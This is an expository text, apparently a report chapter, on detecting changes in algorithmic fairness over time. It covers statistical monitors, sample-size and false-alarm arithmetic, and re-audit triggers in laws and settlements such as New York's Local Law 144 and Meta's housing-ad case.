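Losing people's acceptance can also have practical consequences. In the studies that Starke and colleagues review, job applicants who felt an automated process had treated them badly were more likely to consider suing. Students who thought an admissions algorithm was unfair were more inclined to protest, and those who objected to the procedure were more inclined to leave the university. These are stated intentions, and people don't always act on them. The loan players, who had a little money at stake, mostly kept applying to a bank they thought was unfair.

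A fall in acceptance differs from decay because the disparity that the intervention removed is still gone. Whether the owner should change the fix depends on why they chose it. If a hospital equalised its rates of missed diagnoses across groups to prevent harm, lower ratings from patients are a reason to explain the system better, and perhaps to check it again, but not to miss more diagnoses in one group. If the food network chose equal shares by a vote, it should hold another vote.

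## How to detect that fairness has changed

Regulators publish changes to their tests, but a fairness gap can widen unnoticed, so a system's owner has to keep measuring it. A fairness monitor is software that repeats the measurement while the system is in use and raises an alarm if the gap gets too large.

### From a decision to an alarm

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples wants to know whether its lower cut-off for group B still achieves equal opportunity. Its monitor works like this:

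1. The lender records every decision, with the date, the applicant's score, the cut-off and the version of the model.
2. It records or estimates each applicant's group.
3. It adds the outcome once it knows whether the borrower repaid.
4. The monitor calculates the share of repayers approved in each group, the gap between the two shares and a margin of error.
5. An alarm rule compares the gap with a limit. The lender chooses the limit and an acceptable rate of false alarms before it sees any results.
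6. If the alarm goes off, someone finds out why and responds, for example by correcting a data error, restoring the previous model or choosing new cut-offs.

Changes in fairness are hard to detect, even though the arithmetic is simple, because the smaller group often contains too few people for a reliable measurement and the lender never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

### How many people a monitor needs

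Suppose the model approves 80% of would-be repayers in one group and 75% in the other. The number of qualified people needed from each group to detect that difference is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true positive rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. With rates of 0.80 and 0.75, n is about 1,090.

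If the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants and 10% of its members qualify, only one applicant in 100 counts towards that total, so the lender would need about 109,000 applicants. If the larger group qualifies at the same rate, those applicants would also include about 9,800 qualified people from that group. Using all of them makes the comparison more precise and reduces the number of applicants needed to about 64,000. At 1,000 applications a week, that would still take more than a year.

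Demographic parity is easier to monitor because it counts every applicant, qualified or not. Detecting the same 5-point difference in approval rates would take about a tenth as many applicants.

Monitoring with too little data can make an unfair system look fair. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an auditing procedure on simulated patients with 16 diseases. Error rates differed between age groups by 11 points on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for any disease. The smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. For 12 of the 15 patient characteristics tested, the average gap was smaller than the audit could reliably detect, although for ten of those 12 the gap was still statistically significant for most diseases. They recommend reporting the smallest detectable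 gap with every result, so that readers can tell whether there was no gap or too few patients to detect one.

Small samples can also cause false alarms. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the earliest checks compared one estimate with a fixed limit, such as the four-fifths rule. Suppose an employer selects half the applicants from each group in the long run, but only 20 people from the smaller group apply each month. Chance alone will push that group's rate below 40%, and so the impact ratio below 0.8, in about 13% of months. Researchers have since turned to confidence intervals and significance tests, which account for sample size.

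### Why frequent testing causes false alarms

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the lender runs an independent test every week for a year and the gap is always zero, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Testing several groups or several measures of fairness raises that chance further.

The lender could make each test stricter by dividing the 5% by 52 and testing at about 0.1% each week. The chance of a false alarm over the whole year is then at most 5%. But each test needs more than twice as many people to detect the same gap, and the lender has to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

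Reusing the earlier data in each new test doesn't solve the problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who checks the interval after every batch can stop when it happens to be misleading.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees a monitor can give. A pointwise guarantee means that at any one date, the margin of error has a 95% chance of including the true value. Over an unlimited run, such a monitor is almost certain to be wrong at some point. A uniform guarantee means that there is a 95% chance of the margin including the true value at every date. For a single approval rate that stays constant, the margins after t decisions are:

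pointwise: √( ln(2/δ) / 2t )

uniform: √( 1.1 × [2 ln(π ln t / √6) + ln(2/δ)] / t )

Here δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, the formulas give these margins:

| Decisions observed | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.4 points | ±1.0 point |

Allowing checks at any time therefore makes the margin a little more than twice as wide, and an owner would need about five times as many decisions to get the narrower margin back. That is difficult for a small lender but feasible for a platform that makes millions of decisions.

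### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a test that an auditor can check after every decision. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system is unfair. Before each round, she decides how much to stake. She then learns the system's decisions about one person from each group, and her wealth changes:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)]

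A decision is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and λ is the auditor's bet. If the system treats the groups equally, her expected wealth stays at $1 however she bets. By Ville's inequality, there is then at most a 5% chance that her wealth will ever reach $20. She raises the alarm at $20 and can check as often as she likes, because the 5% limit covers the whole audit.

For example, the lender's approval rates were 64% in group A and 50% in group B after some of group B's applicants fell below the cut-off. Suppose the gambler always sets λ at 0.2. Her wealth rises by 20% when the lender approves the applicant from group A and rejects the one from group B, which happens in 32% of pairs. It falls by 20% when the reverse happens, in 18% of pairs. Otherwise it stays the same. On average, she reaches $20 after roughly 170 pairs. If group B supplies a tenth of the applicants, it takes about 1,700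 applications to form that many pairs.

In practice, an auditor doesn't know in advance which group the system favours or by how much, so λ starts at zero and a formula adjusts it after each pair, allowing bets of up to half of the gambler's wealth in either direction. The time to an alarm grows roughly with 1 / gap², so a gap half as large takes at least four times as long to detect.

A test for exact equality would be wrong for this lender because its fix achieved equal opportunity but left a 4-point gap in approval rates from the start. The alarm would eventually go off even if nothing had changed. Chugg and colleagues offer a version with a tolerance. The gambler splits her dollar between two games, one for each direction of unfairness, and subtracts the tolerance from the difference in every round. The auditor raises the alarm when either stake has grown 40-fold. Detection time then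 depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, a gap of 6 points takes at least 25 times as long to detect as a gap of 10.

The method also works if a change in the population or the model opens the gap later. The delay in detecting the gap, counted from when it opens, is of the same order as for a gap present from the start. The test may miss a gap that closes soon after it opens.

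Chugg and colleagues compared betting with ordinary tests run on successive batches of data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance. Without a correction for repeated testing, the batch tests were sometimes faster, but only when they raised false alarms about fair models more than half the time. With the correction, they were slower than betting. The researchers also staged a change, using real records but replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. Betting again did better, and even the corrected batch tests sometimes raised more false alarms than they should have.

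### Monitoring a population that reacts

The betting test compares decisions. A lender might instead want to track how its decisions affect people, such as whether the two groups' average credit scores are moving apart. Those averages change with every loan, so the lender can't measure them by simply averaging the scores of past applicants.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that estimates the difference between two groups' average credit scores as lending changes those scores. It assumes that the monitor is given a rule for how much each event changes a group's average. In the paper's lending example, a repayment raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, unless the score is already at its limit. In a group of 10,000 people, 500 repayments and 200 defaults would raise the average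 by 0.03 points. The monitor subtracts the accumulated change from each new applicant's score, averages the results to estimate the group's starting average, and adds the total change back to estimate the current one. It does this for both groups and reports the difference with a margin of error.

In a simulation, a monitor that estimated the gap between groups took about 3 microseconds to process each new event, and its estimates matched the true gap. The monitor also showed that a lender that enforced equal opportunity ended up with a larger gap than one interested only in profit. Delayed harm of this kind is hard to detect by checking approval rates.

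The method needs no information about how the lender makes decisions, but it does need each person's score, group, decision and response, and the response must arrive immediately. It also needs the correct rule for how scores change. If a rejection lowers a credit score, as some researchers assume, a monitor that assumes rejections don't affect scores will become less accurate with every rejection, and its margin of error won't reflect this. The guarantee is also only pointwise, meaning that it applies to each estimate separately rather than to all of them together.

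*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) provides uniform guarantees for systems whose behaviour follows a Markov chain, in which the chance of each event depends only on the current state. If the monitor can't observe the full state, it also needs an upper limit on how long the system takes to settle into its long-run pattern. Cano and colleagues explain why with a system that switches between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. If the system rarely switches, a monitor that assumes independent tosses will report, with high confidence, a bias that disappears in the long run. A lender could have the same problem if applicants arrive in waves, for example after an advertising campaign in one district.

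These monitors only warn, but Cano and colleagues also describe enforcers, which override individual decisions to keep a fairness measure within a target range. If approvals in group B fell too low, an enforcer might approve the next applicant from that group whom the model would have rejected. This keeps the measure on target but doesn't fix the underlying problem, and the applicant gets the loan because of when she applied.

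### When outcomes arrive late or not at all

A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays. During that time, it can monitor approval rates, which it can measure without knowing who repays, or an early sign such as a missed payment in the first three months. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* uses this approach, called proxy monitoring. But an early sign reliably indicates the fairness gap only while it predicts default equally well in both groups, and someone has to check that against the full outcomes when they arrive.

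However long a lender waits, it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose the share of people who would repay rises from 30% to 45% among the 400 people in group B's lowest band, all of whom the lender rejects. The lender still approves 480 people in group B who would repay, but the total who would repay has risen from 600 to 660. The group's true positive rate has fallen from 80% to 73%, and equal opportunity no longer holds. The lender's records are the same as before, because the change happened only among people who didn't get loans.

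According to Cano and colleagues, researchers traditionally assume away this problem by treating the outcome as known whatever the decision. Chugg and colleagues' method can correct for samples that overrepresent some people by weighting each person by their share of the population divided by their chance of being in the sample. But this requires everyone to have some chance of being in the sample, and rejected applicants have none.

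The lender could approve a random 5% of the people it would otherwise reject and count each of them as 20 people in the calculation. In group B, that would mean 20 extra loans per 1,000 applicants, and if the repayment rate in the lowest band is still 30%, about 14 of those borrowers would default. The estimate of the band's repayment rate would also have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the lender would have to repeat this for many rounds. A lender that won't do this can still measure how often approved borrowers repay in each group, but it can't monitor equal opportunity.

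If a hospital's model warns that a patient is likely to return within a month, and staff then prevent the return, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. If the staff's help works better for one group than for another, the model will seem to raise more false alarms about that group. Davis and colleagues list this kind of biased feedback as an unsolved problem in their review of model maintenance.

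### When nobody recorded the group

An owner who doesn't know people's race or sex can ask a sample of them, or estimate it from names and addresses, as Meta does for its housing advertisements. Errors in the estimates usually make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. If two groups are the same size, 20% of each is mislabeled, and the errors are unrelated to the decisions, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6. The owner would then need nearly three times as many people to detect it. If the errors are related to the decisions, the measured gap can be too large or too small.

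Another option is to let an algorithm search for groups of similar cases in which the model does badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a test on 223,228 chest X-rays, using a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information, such as patients' demographics, and from 61% to 90% across the groups the algorithm found.

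Part of the wider range is to be expected because the method can draw its own group boundaries. The researchers could often explain the groups by patient characteristics or by how staff took the X-rays. But if the model performs badly for a group because of a particular scanner, that isn't evidence of discrimination. The method can help a model's owner find groups to investigate, but it can't establish whether a fairness fix still works for women or for Black patients.

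### Monitoring scores instead of outcomes

Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, describe a monitor that doesn't need outcomes. It compares the scores a model gives to two groups. It sorts each group's scores from lowest to highest, divides them into the same number of equal-sized bins and takes the difference between the groups' average scores in each bin:

QDD in bin b = average score of group 1 in bin b − average score of group 2 in bin b

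QDD stands for quantile demographic disparity. With ten bins, for instance, the monitor compares the top tenth of women with the top tenth of men. The owner chooses the groups, the number of bins and the gap that triggers an alert. The alert shows which of the model's inputs contributed most to the gap.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a fairness monitor on an invented model that predicted the starting salaries of 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, they added a data error that erased women's postgraduate degrees, which lowered the prediction for each affected woman by $20,000. The average difference between women's and men's predicted salaries went from $156 to −$8,677, and the monitor correctly traced the gap to education. On the third day, they removed the error and the gap returned to normal.

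A monitor based on the impact ratio could easily have missed this. When the researchers counted everyone above $50,000 as selected, the ratio on the second day was 0.99. With a cutoff of $100,000 it was 0.85, and it fell below the usual warning level only at $200,000, where it was 0.66.

QDD also can't always distinguish changes that affect approvals from changes that don't. In the lending example, group B's average score drops by 0.03 whether 100 of its members fall from the top score to the middle one or from the middle score to the lowest. With a single bin, as in the salary test, QDD is the same in both cases. But only the second change affects approvals, lowering group B's approval rate by 10 points.

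QDD also can't show whether the scores are right. If people in group B with a score of 0.6 start repaying only 30% of the time, their scores stay the same and so does QDD. QDD doesn't detect a fix that works through separate cut-offs either, because changing a cut-off doesn't change the scores. The owner still needs to know each person's group. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using QDD alongside measures based on outcomes.

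### Why a general drift alarm is not enough

Many organisations already monitor their models for drift in the input data or for falling accuracy, but these checks may not detect changes in fairness. Deho and colleagues found that the size of data drift doesn't predict the size or direction of unfairness.

An alarm based on overall accuracy can miss a decline in one group. If accuracy falls by 9 percentage points in a group that makes up 10% of applicants and rises by 1 point among everyone else, overall accuracy doesn't change. An alarm can also lead to the wrong repair. For example, recalibrating the pneumonia model at the veterans' hospitals didn't close the racial gap in its accuracy.

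Davis and colleagues' review includes a rare record of monitoring two models in live use, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The monitoring covered overall performance, not fairness, and neither model had a documented fairness fix. One model estimates the risk of suicidal behaviour. During its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to attempt or seriously consider suicide. In February 2021 the number rose to 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader range of patients. Among the original kind of patient the number was still 22, so the model hadn't deteriorated.

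A model that predicts hospital readmissions began to overestimate how many patients would return. This could mean that the model was getting worse or that the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions. The results of a fairness monitor would be ambiguous in the same way if care improved faster for one group.

A drift alarm is still a useful reason to measure the gap sooner, since it needs no outcomes and can go off quickly. But the gap needs its own alarm, preferably one that responds to changes in both directions. Ceross and Zhu simulate such an alarm, which monitors the gaps in true and false positive rates. They compare it with one that responds only when the model's overall error rises. For both alarms, outcomes arrive one period late.

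### Detection delays and false alarms

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial tool, recalculates bias measures for each scheduled window of live data. According to Narla, the tool sends an alert if a window's confidence interval falls outside the allowed range. Because it checks each window separately, it can miss bias that stays slightly outside that range for months.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up such excesses:

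new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + gap − limit)

At each check, this method takes the amount by which the fairness gap exceeds a limit and adds it to a running total. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold. Narla used this method on models with an actual fairness fix, setting the limit at 0.11 and the threshold at 0.1. With these settings, a steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 per check and triggers the alarm at the third check. A steady gap of 0.13 takes about twice as long.

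Narla tested the monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset, moving each fixed model's gap 60% of the way back to its value before the fix. In nine cases the alarm went off within two checks of deployment, because the fix had never brought the gap below 0.1. A one-time audit might have recorded some of these as improvements. In five cases the fix had worked, and the alarm went off seven or eight checks after the gap began to grow. In the other seven cases it never went off. In one of these, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, but not for long enough to reach the alarm's threshold.

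Roy and colleagues also measured false alarms. For each window of 1,200 simulated patients, their monitor compared the error rates of patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. After 20 windows, they made the model miss more of the sick patients in the disadvantaged group. They ran the simulation 48 times at each of three thresholds, set at multiples of the normal variation in the gap between the two groups' error rates.

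| Threshold | Shifts detected | Average delay, in windows | Total false alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times normal variation | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

In a hospital that sees 1,200 such patients a month, the middle threshold would produce a false alarm about every 21 months. It would detect a shift after an average of two and a half months, during which the model would assess about 3,000 patients. The average delays include only the shifts that the monitor detected, which makes the strictest threshold look better than it is.

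The averages also hide a large difference between the three simulated populations. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one population, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. A hospital that tuned its alarm on one population and used it on another could therefore get far more false alarms or missed shifts than it expected. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate first, then setting the threshold with data from the population where the monitor will run, and resetting it when that population changes.

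An outside auditor usually can't observe a company's stream of decisions, but may be able to send the model test cases. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a way to do this with as few queries as possible. The auditor draws cases one at a time from a fixed pool, records the model's answers and stops once there is enough evidence that the gap is within or outside the tolerance. Repeating the audit with the same pool could reveal a change in the model, but not a change in the applicants.

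None of these studies measured a fairness monitor's detection delay or false-alarm rate on a system in use. An owner can roughly estimate both by replaying past records through the monitor. Records from a period when the gap was stable give the false-alarm rate, and adding an artificial gap to the same records gives the delay.

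## When to audit again, and who must do it

A fairness monitor alerts the organisation that runs it. Regulators, courts and job applicants rarely see these alerts and have to rely on audits, in which someone measures a system's decisions against a stated standard and reports the result. An audit describes a system at one point in time, so any rule that relies on audits must specify which date or event requires a new one. This re-audit trigger can be a fixed date, a change to the system, a change in the population or market, or a complaint.

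### What each trigger catches

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Any gap that is open on that date, whatever caused it | Gaps that open and close between audits |
| Change to the system | Retraining, new cut-offs, an announced replacement of a rented model | A changing population, and changes the provider doesn't announce |
| Change in the population or market | Shifts that show up in prices or in applicants' features | A new model, and changes in how people with the same features behave |
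| Complaint | Harm that someone notices, and objections to the standard itself | Harm that nobody can see from their own case |

Audits on a fixed schedule can catch problems nobody has noticed, but they can be slow to do so. If a gap opens on a random day and stays open, a yearly audit finds it six months later on average. Auditing every three months cuts the average wait to about six weeks, at roughly four times the cost. Each audit also has only a quarter as many new applicants to examine, which doubles its margin of error. For a small employer, frequent audits can be more expensive and less informative unless the auditor combines data from several periods.

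Requiring an audit only when a system changes costs nothing while the system stays the same, but it also leaves an unchanged system unexamined. Liu gives the example of the credit-score models that US mortgage lenders had to use, which dated from the early 2000s and stayed in force until a regulator approved replacements in 2022. Under such a rule, those models would have gone unaudited for about two decades, through a housing crash and a recession.

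A rule requiring a new audit whenever the population or market shifts would have led to several audits in those years. Such a rule works best where someone can predict how a shift will affect the fairness gap, which is easier for property tax than for lending or hiring.

People can only complain about what they can see. A rejected borrower knows her own result but not how the lender treats the other group. Housing ads are an extreme case, because nobody knows which ads they weren't shown. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) credit journalists, civil-rights audits and academic researchers with exposing bias in how the company delivered ads. The official complaint came from the US housing department itself, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

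But of these triggers, only complaints can show that people reject the standard. If the members of a food-donation network no longer want equal shares, an annual audit that checks for equal shares will keep passing the algorithm until one of them objects.

### What the rules require

| Rule | When someone must check again | Who must arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Every year that a hiring tool stays in use | The employer or employment agency |
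| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | After a substantial modification | The system's provider |
| Colorado's 2024 act (since repealed) | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | The organisation using the system |
| SafeRent settlement, 2024 | Before using a new tenant-screening score | SafeRent |
| Meta settlement, 2022 | Every four months | Meta, with an outside reviewer |

Liu, who compares these rules, points out that none of them ties the timing of an audit to movements in the market.

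A New York City law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. As *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains, the audit covers sex and race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary that includes the impact ratios and notify candidates or employees. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

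*Applied and Filtered* cites Wright and colleagues (2024), who found published audit reports from only 5% of covered employers. Of those reports, 96% had passing impact ratios.

Both figures are hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. A missing report could mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The pass rate probably makes the tools look fairer than they are, since an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

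Readers may also learn little about any one job from a published pass. The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data pooled from several employers. Suppose one employer selects 50% of men and 30% of women, a second does the reverse, and each gets the same number of applicants of each sex. Both have an impact ratio of 0.6, well below the usual warning level, but the pooled ratio is 1. If the first employer's applicants then double, the pooled ratio falls to 0.85, even though neither employer treats anyone differently. A yearly series of pooled audits can therefore show drift when no employer's selection rates have changed, and it can hide disparities that have been there all along. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* stresses the difference between aggregate ratios and those for single positions, which the city's guidance doesn't address.

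The law also covers only the tool, but other steps in recruitment can exclude people. *Applied and Filtered* examined a Barcelona employment agency and found no candidates aged 55 or over in the data, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An audit limited to sex and race would not have revealed this in any year.

Secrecy makes such gaps harder to trace. The vendor of Barcelona's search platform shared neither its matching rules nor the results of any fairness tests of its own. An auditor can still measure selection rates without the vendor's code if someone has recorded who was available and who was left out. But the agency had no record of the candidates the platform left out of its search results. An employer could require such a record in its contract, and a vendor would find it harder to refuse this on grounds of trade secrecy than to refuse a request for its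 source code.

The EU AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk. Article 43(4) requires a substantially modified system to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. This data would include evidence of a changing population, which Article 43(4) doesn't cover, but Liu notes that Article 72 doesn't specify what should trigger a review.

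The Act also requires a company that sells hiring software built on another firm's language model to monitor its own product, although the other firm decides when the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* finds no notice period in the Act for such changes. High-risk systems don't have to comply with any of this until 2 December 2027, because amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed the deadline.

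Colorado's 2024 act came closest to combining triggers. It required an impact assessment when an organisation began using a high-risk system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The annual assessment would have caught some of what the modification rule missed, while the 90-day deadline would have shortened the wait for an assessment after a new model was introduced.

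In May 2026 the state replaced that act with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the assessments. Liu describes the new law as centring on notice, explanations of adverse outcomes and human review. These help people challenge decisions about themselves, but they are a poor substitute for measuring gaps between groups. An explanation of one rejection doesn't show how often the system rejects people in another group. A reviewer who sees only contested cases could correct them all without learning that one group has far more of them.

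### A fairness fix under court supervision

The settlement over Meta's housing ads went further than any of these laws by requiring a continuous fix, numeric targets and regular outside review. A federal court in New York approved it on 27 June 2022. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and stopped using a tool that delivered housing ads to people who resembled other users. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets and said court oversight would run through 27 June 2026.

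Meta's system works by changing what an advertiser bids. When a user is about to see an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. As Imana and colleagues describe it, the ad with the highest total value has the best chance of winning:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + ad quality

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.05, so its total is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25. It loses to an ad with a total of 0.28. If the housing ad has so far reached too few women, the system can multiply its bid by 1.2 for a user whose profile suggests that showing her the ad would reduce the imbalance. The total rises to 12 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.29, and the housing ad wins.

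The component that adjusts the bid uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's audience. It doesn't receive the user's sex or race, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used those attributes directly.

The targets rose during 2023. The table shows them for ads with more than 1,000 views. It also shows the results that Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, verified for the first four months of 2023 and those it verified a year later. Each figure is the share of ads whose variance (the gap between an ad's actual and eligible audiences) is within the stated limit.

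| | Target, early 2023 | Result | Target, early 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

If the early targets had stayed in force, Meta could have let the system get slightly worse and still passed. Under the higher targets, the margin for race at the 10% limit shrank from 5 percentage points to 1.9, even though the results improved.

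Repeating the review also exposed a fault in the measurement, which a one-time audit would have ended too early to find. Meta estimates who is eligible to see an ad from a sample of users. Guidehouse built an artificial dataset to test the sampling, and when Meta investigated the results, it found that a software problem had made some samples too small. Meta introduced a replacement on 16 January 2024. Guidehouse calculated that neither this problem nor Meta's omission of some ads from the measurement was large enough to change the verdict.

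But Guidehouse's independence is limited. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse does not place its own test ads or receive information about what the system costs advertisers.

### What an outside test found

Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once without the label. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they used six other ads, including ones for a hair product, golf and universities. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They tested race and sex separately, with three audiences for each, which made 36 pairs.

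In all 18 pairs, variance for race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The system had less to correct for sex, because 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads were already within 5%.

These results support the official reports, but they are partly circular. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the target audience for Meta's system, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system. Those ads' audiences will tend to be close to their own average, so the test is better evidence that the system changed who saw the ads than that it brought the audiences closer to the right target.

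The system also had drawbacks that the official reports don't measure. With it on, an ad reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of its six pairs, the hair-product ad, which Meta's ordinary algorithm showed mainly to Black users and women, reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared. Philosophers call this levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-served group loses while the other group gains nothing. Six pairs of $20 ads are too few to show how often this happens, but the settlement's targets permit it.

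The targets have other weaknesses. They count views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance for sex. They also give every ad above the minimum the same weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving nearly four-fifths of views uncorrected. This is hypothetical, and auditors can't tell from small test ads whether Meta treats large advertisers differently.

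*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the advocacy group Upturn, turns these findings into minimum standards. A platform should measure the number of people reached, include large campaigns, avoid levelling down and give outsiders enough data to check the result. Ebadolahi also notes that the system doesn't protect people from discrimination based on disability or national origin, although the government's original complaint alleged both.

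Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, where no court required a correction. Most of the correction was missing in tests of those categories, which suggests that the binding targets for housing ads mattered. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its views went to Black users. The share was 55–60% when they labelled it as employment or credit, and 60–65% when they left it unlabelled. Variance for the employment and credit versions stayed above the 10% limit set for housing ads. The evidence comes from only one ad, shown to three audiences.

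The housing results from 2024 may therefore not have continued after oversight expired in June 2026. Anyone with an advertiser's account could check by rerunning the paired test, which doesn't require Meta's cooperation.

### When more audits certify the wrong thing

Critics of auditing can object more broadly that auditing a badly chosen measure every four months only certifies the wrong thing more often. In the example of the 100 men and one woman, every audit would give a perfect score.

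The objection is right about frequency. More frequent audits can find a gap sooner and estimate its size more precisely, but an audit that counts views still won't count people, however often it is repeated. Repetition may even make matters worse, because a company under regular review has an incentive to improve the number being reviewed. Bias can also shift to something the audit doesn't measure. For example, DeepSeek's newer model narrowed the gap in the amounts it gave founders but widened the gap in which founders it funded.

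Continuing review did help critics, though, because the settlement's formula and targets were public. Imana and colleagues could therefore work out what the formula allowed and propose a replacement. A secret standard would have had the same flaws but been much harder to criticise. The researchers also tried an alternative in which an advertiser splits the budget between groups, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost.

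A re-audit rule can allow for this by scheduling a review of the measure as well as the result. If the reviewer concludes that "people reached" is the better measure, the auditor should report both the old and new measures for a while. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a sudden change in the score came from the system or from the new definition.

### Timing audits by the market

Liu argues that auditors should time audits by changes in the market rather than by the calendar. In Cook County, an auditor would have found a large gain from the new valuation model in Chicago in 2021 and none in the suburbs over the next two years. An auditor who checked only once could therefore have credited or blamed the model for the effects of changing house prices.

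For property tax, the rule could be simple, because the assessor can tell from prices alone how the burden is shifting. Suppose prices double over five years in the cheapest neighbourhoods and rise by 25% in the most expensive ones, which is close to what happened in the southern suburbs. If prices rise steadily, the assessment ratio of the cheaper homes falls by about 9% a year relative to that of the expensive ones. If the county called for an audit whenever this relative fall reached 10%, the first would be due after about 13 months. By the end of a three-year assessment cycle, the fall would be about 25%.

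The limit should apply in both directions. In this example, the movement at first helps the owners of cheaper homes if the assessor had overvalued them. An audit would still be useful because it would measure how much unfairness remained for a new model to correct, which would keep the county from expecting too much of that model.

Liu expects the same mechanism wherever a model sets values that stay fixed while parts of a market move at different speeds, as in insurance and credit pricing. The calculation is harder in those fields. A home's assessment ratio changes directly with its market price, whereas a lender's fairness gap depends on who crosses a cut-off. Auditors can therefore use a market trigger to decide when to check a lender's model, but not to predict what they will find.

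A market trigger also needs an upper limit on the time between audits. Without one, a faulty model could go unreviewed for ten years if prices hardly moved.

### Following changes of model

When an organisation rents a language model, the most important changes may happen at the provider. *Auditing a Moving Target* proposes two ways to deal with this problem.

One option is to audit a class of models instead of a single model. An auditor would run the same test on a provider's successive models and report which biases persist. The results would remain useful after the provider retires any one model, and many customers could share the cost. However, a bias can fade or reverse between generations, and each customer's prompts and applicants differ. An employer can use a class audit to learn which biases to look for, but still has to measure them in its own system.

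The other way is to give the organisation enough information and control to keep a conventional audit valid. Facchini wants every response to record the model name the customer requested, the model that answered, and a fingerprint (a code that identifies the provider's configuration). Customers should use a pinned version where they can, and treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint as a reason for a new audit.

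They should also preserve the test. In Facchini's study, the original prompt survived only because the files with its exact wording had been kept. An auditor needs that wording, the outcome scale, and even the currency and rounding rules, because a change in any of them could look like a change in the model.

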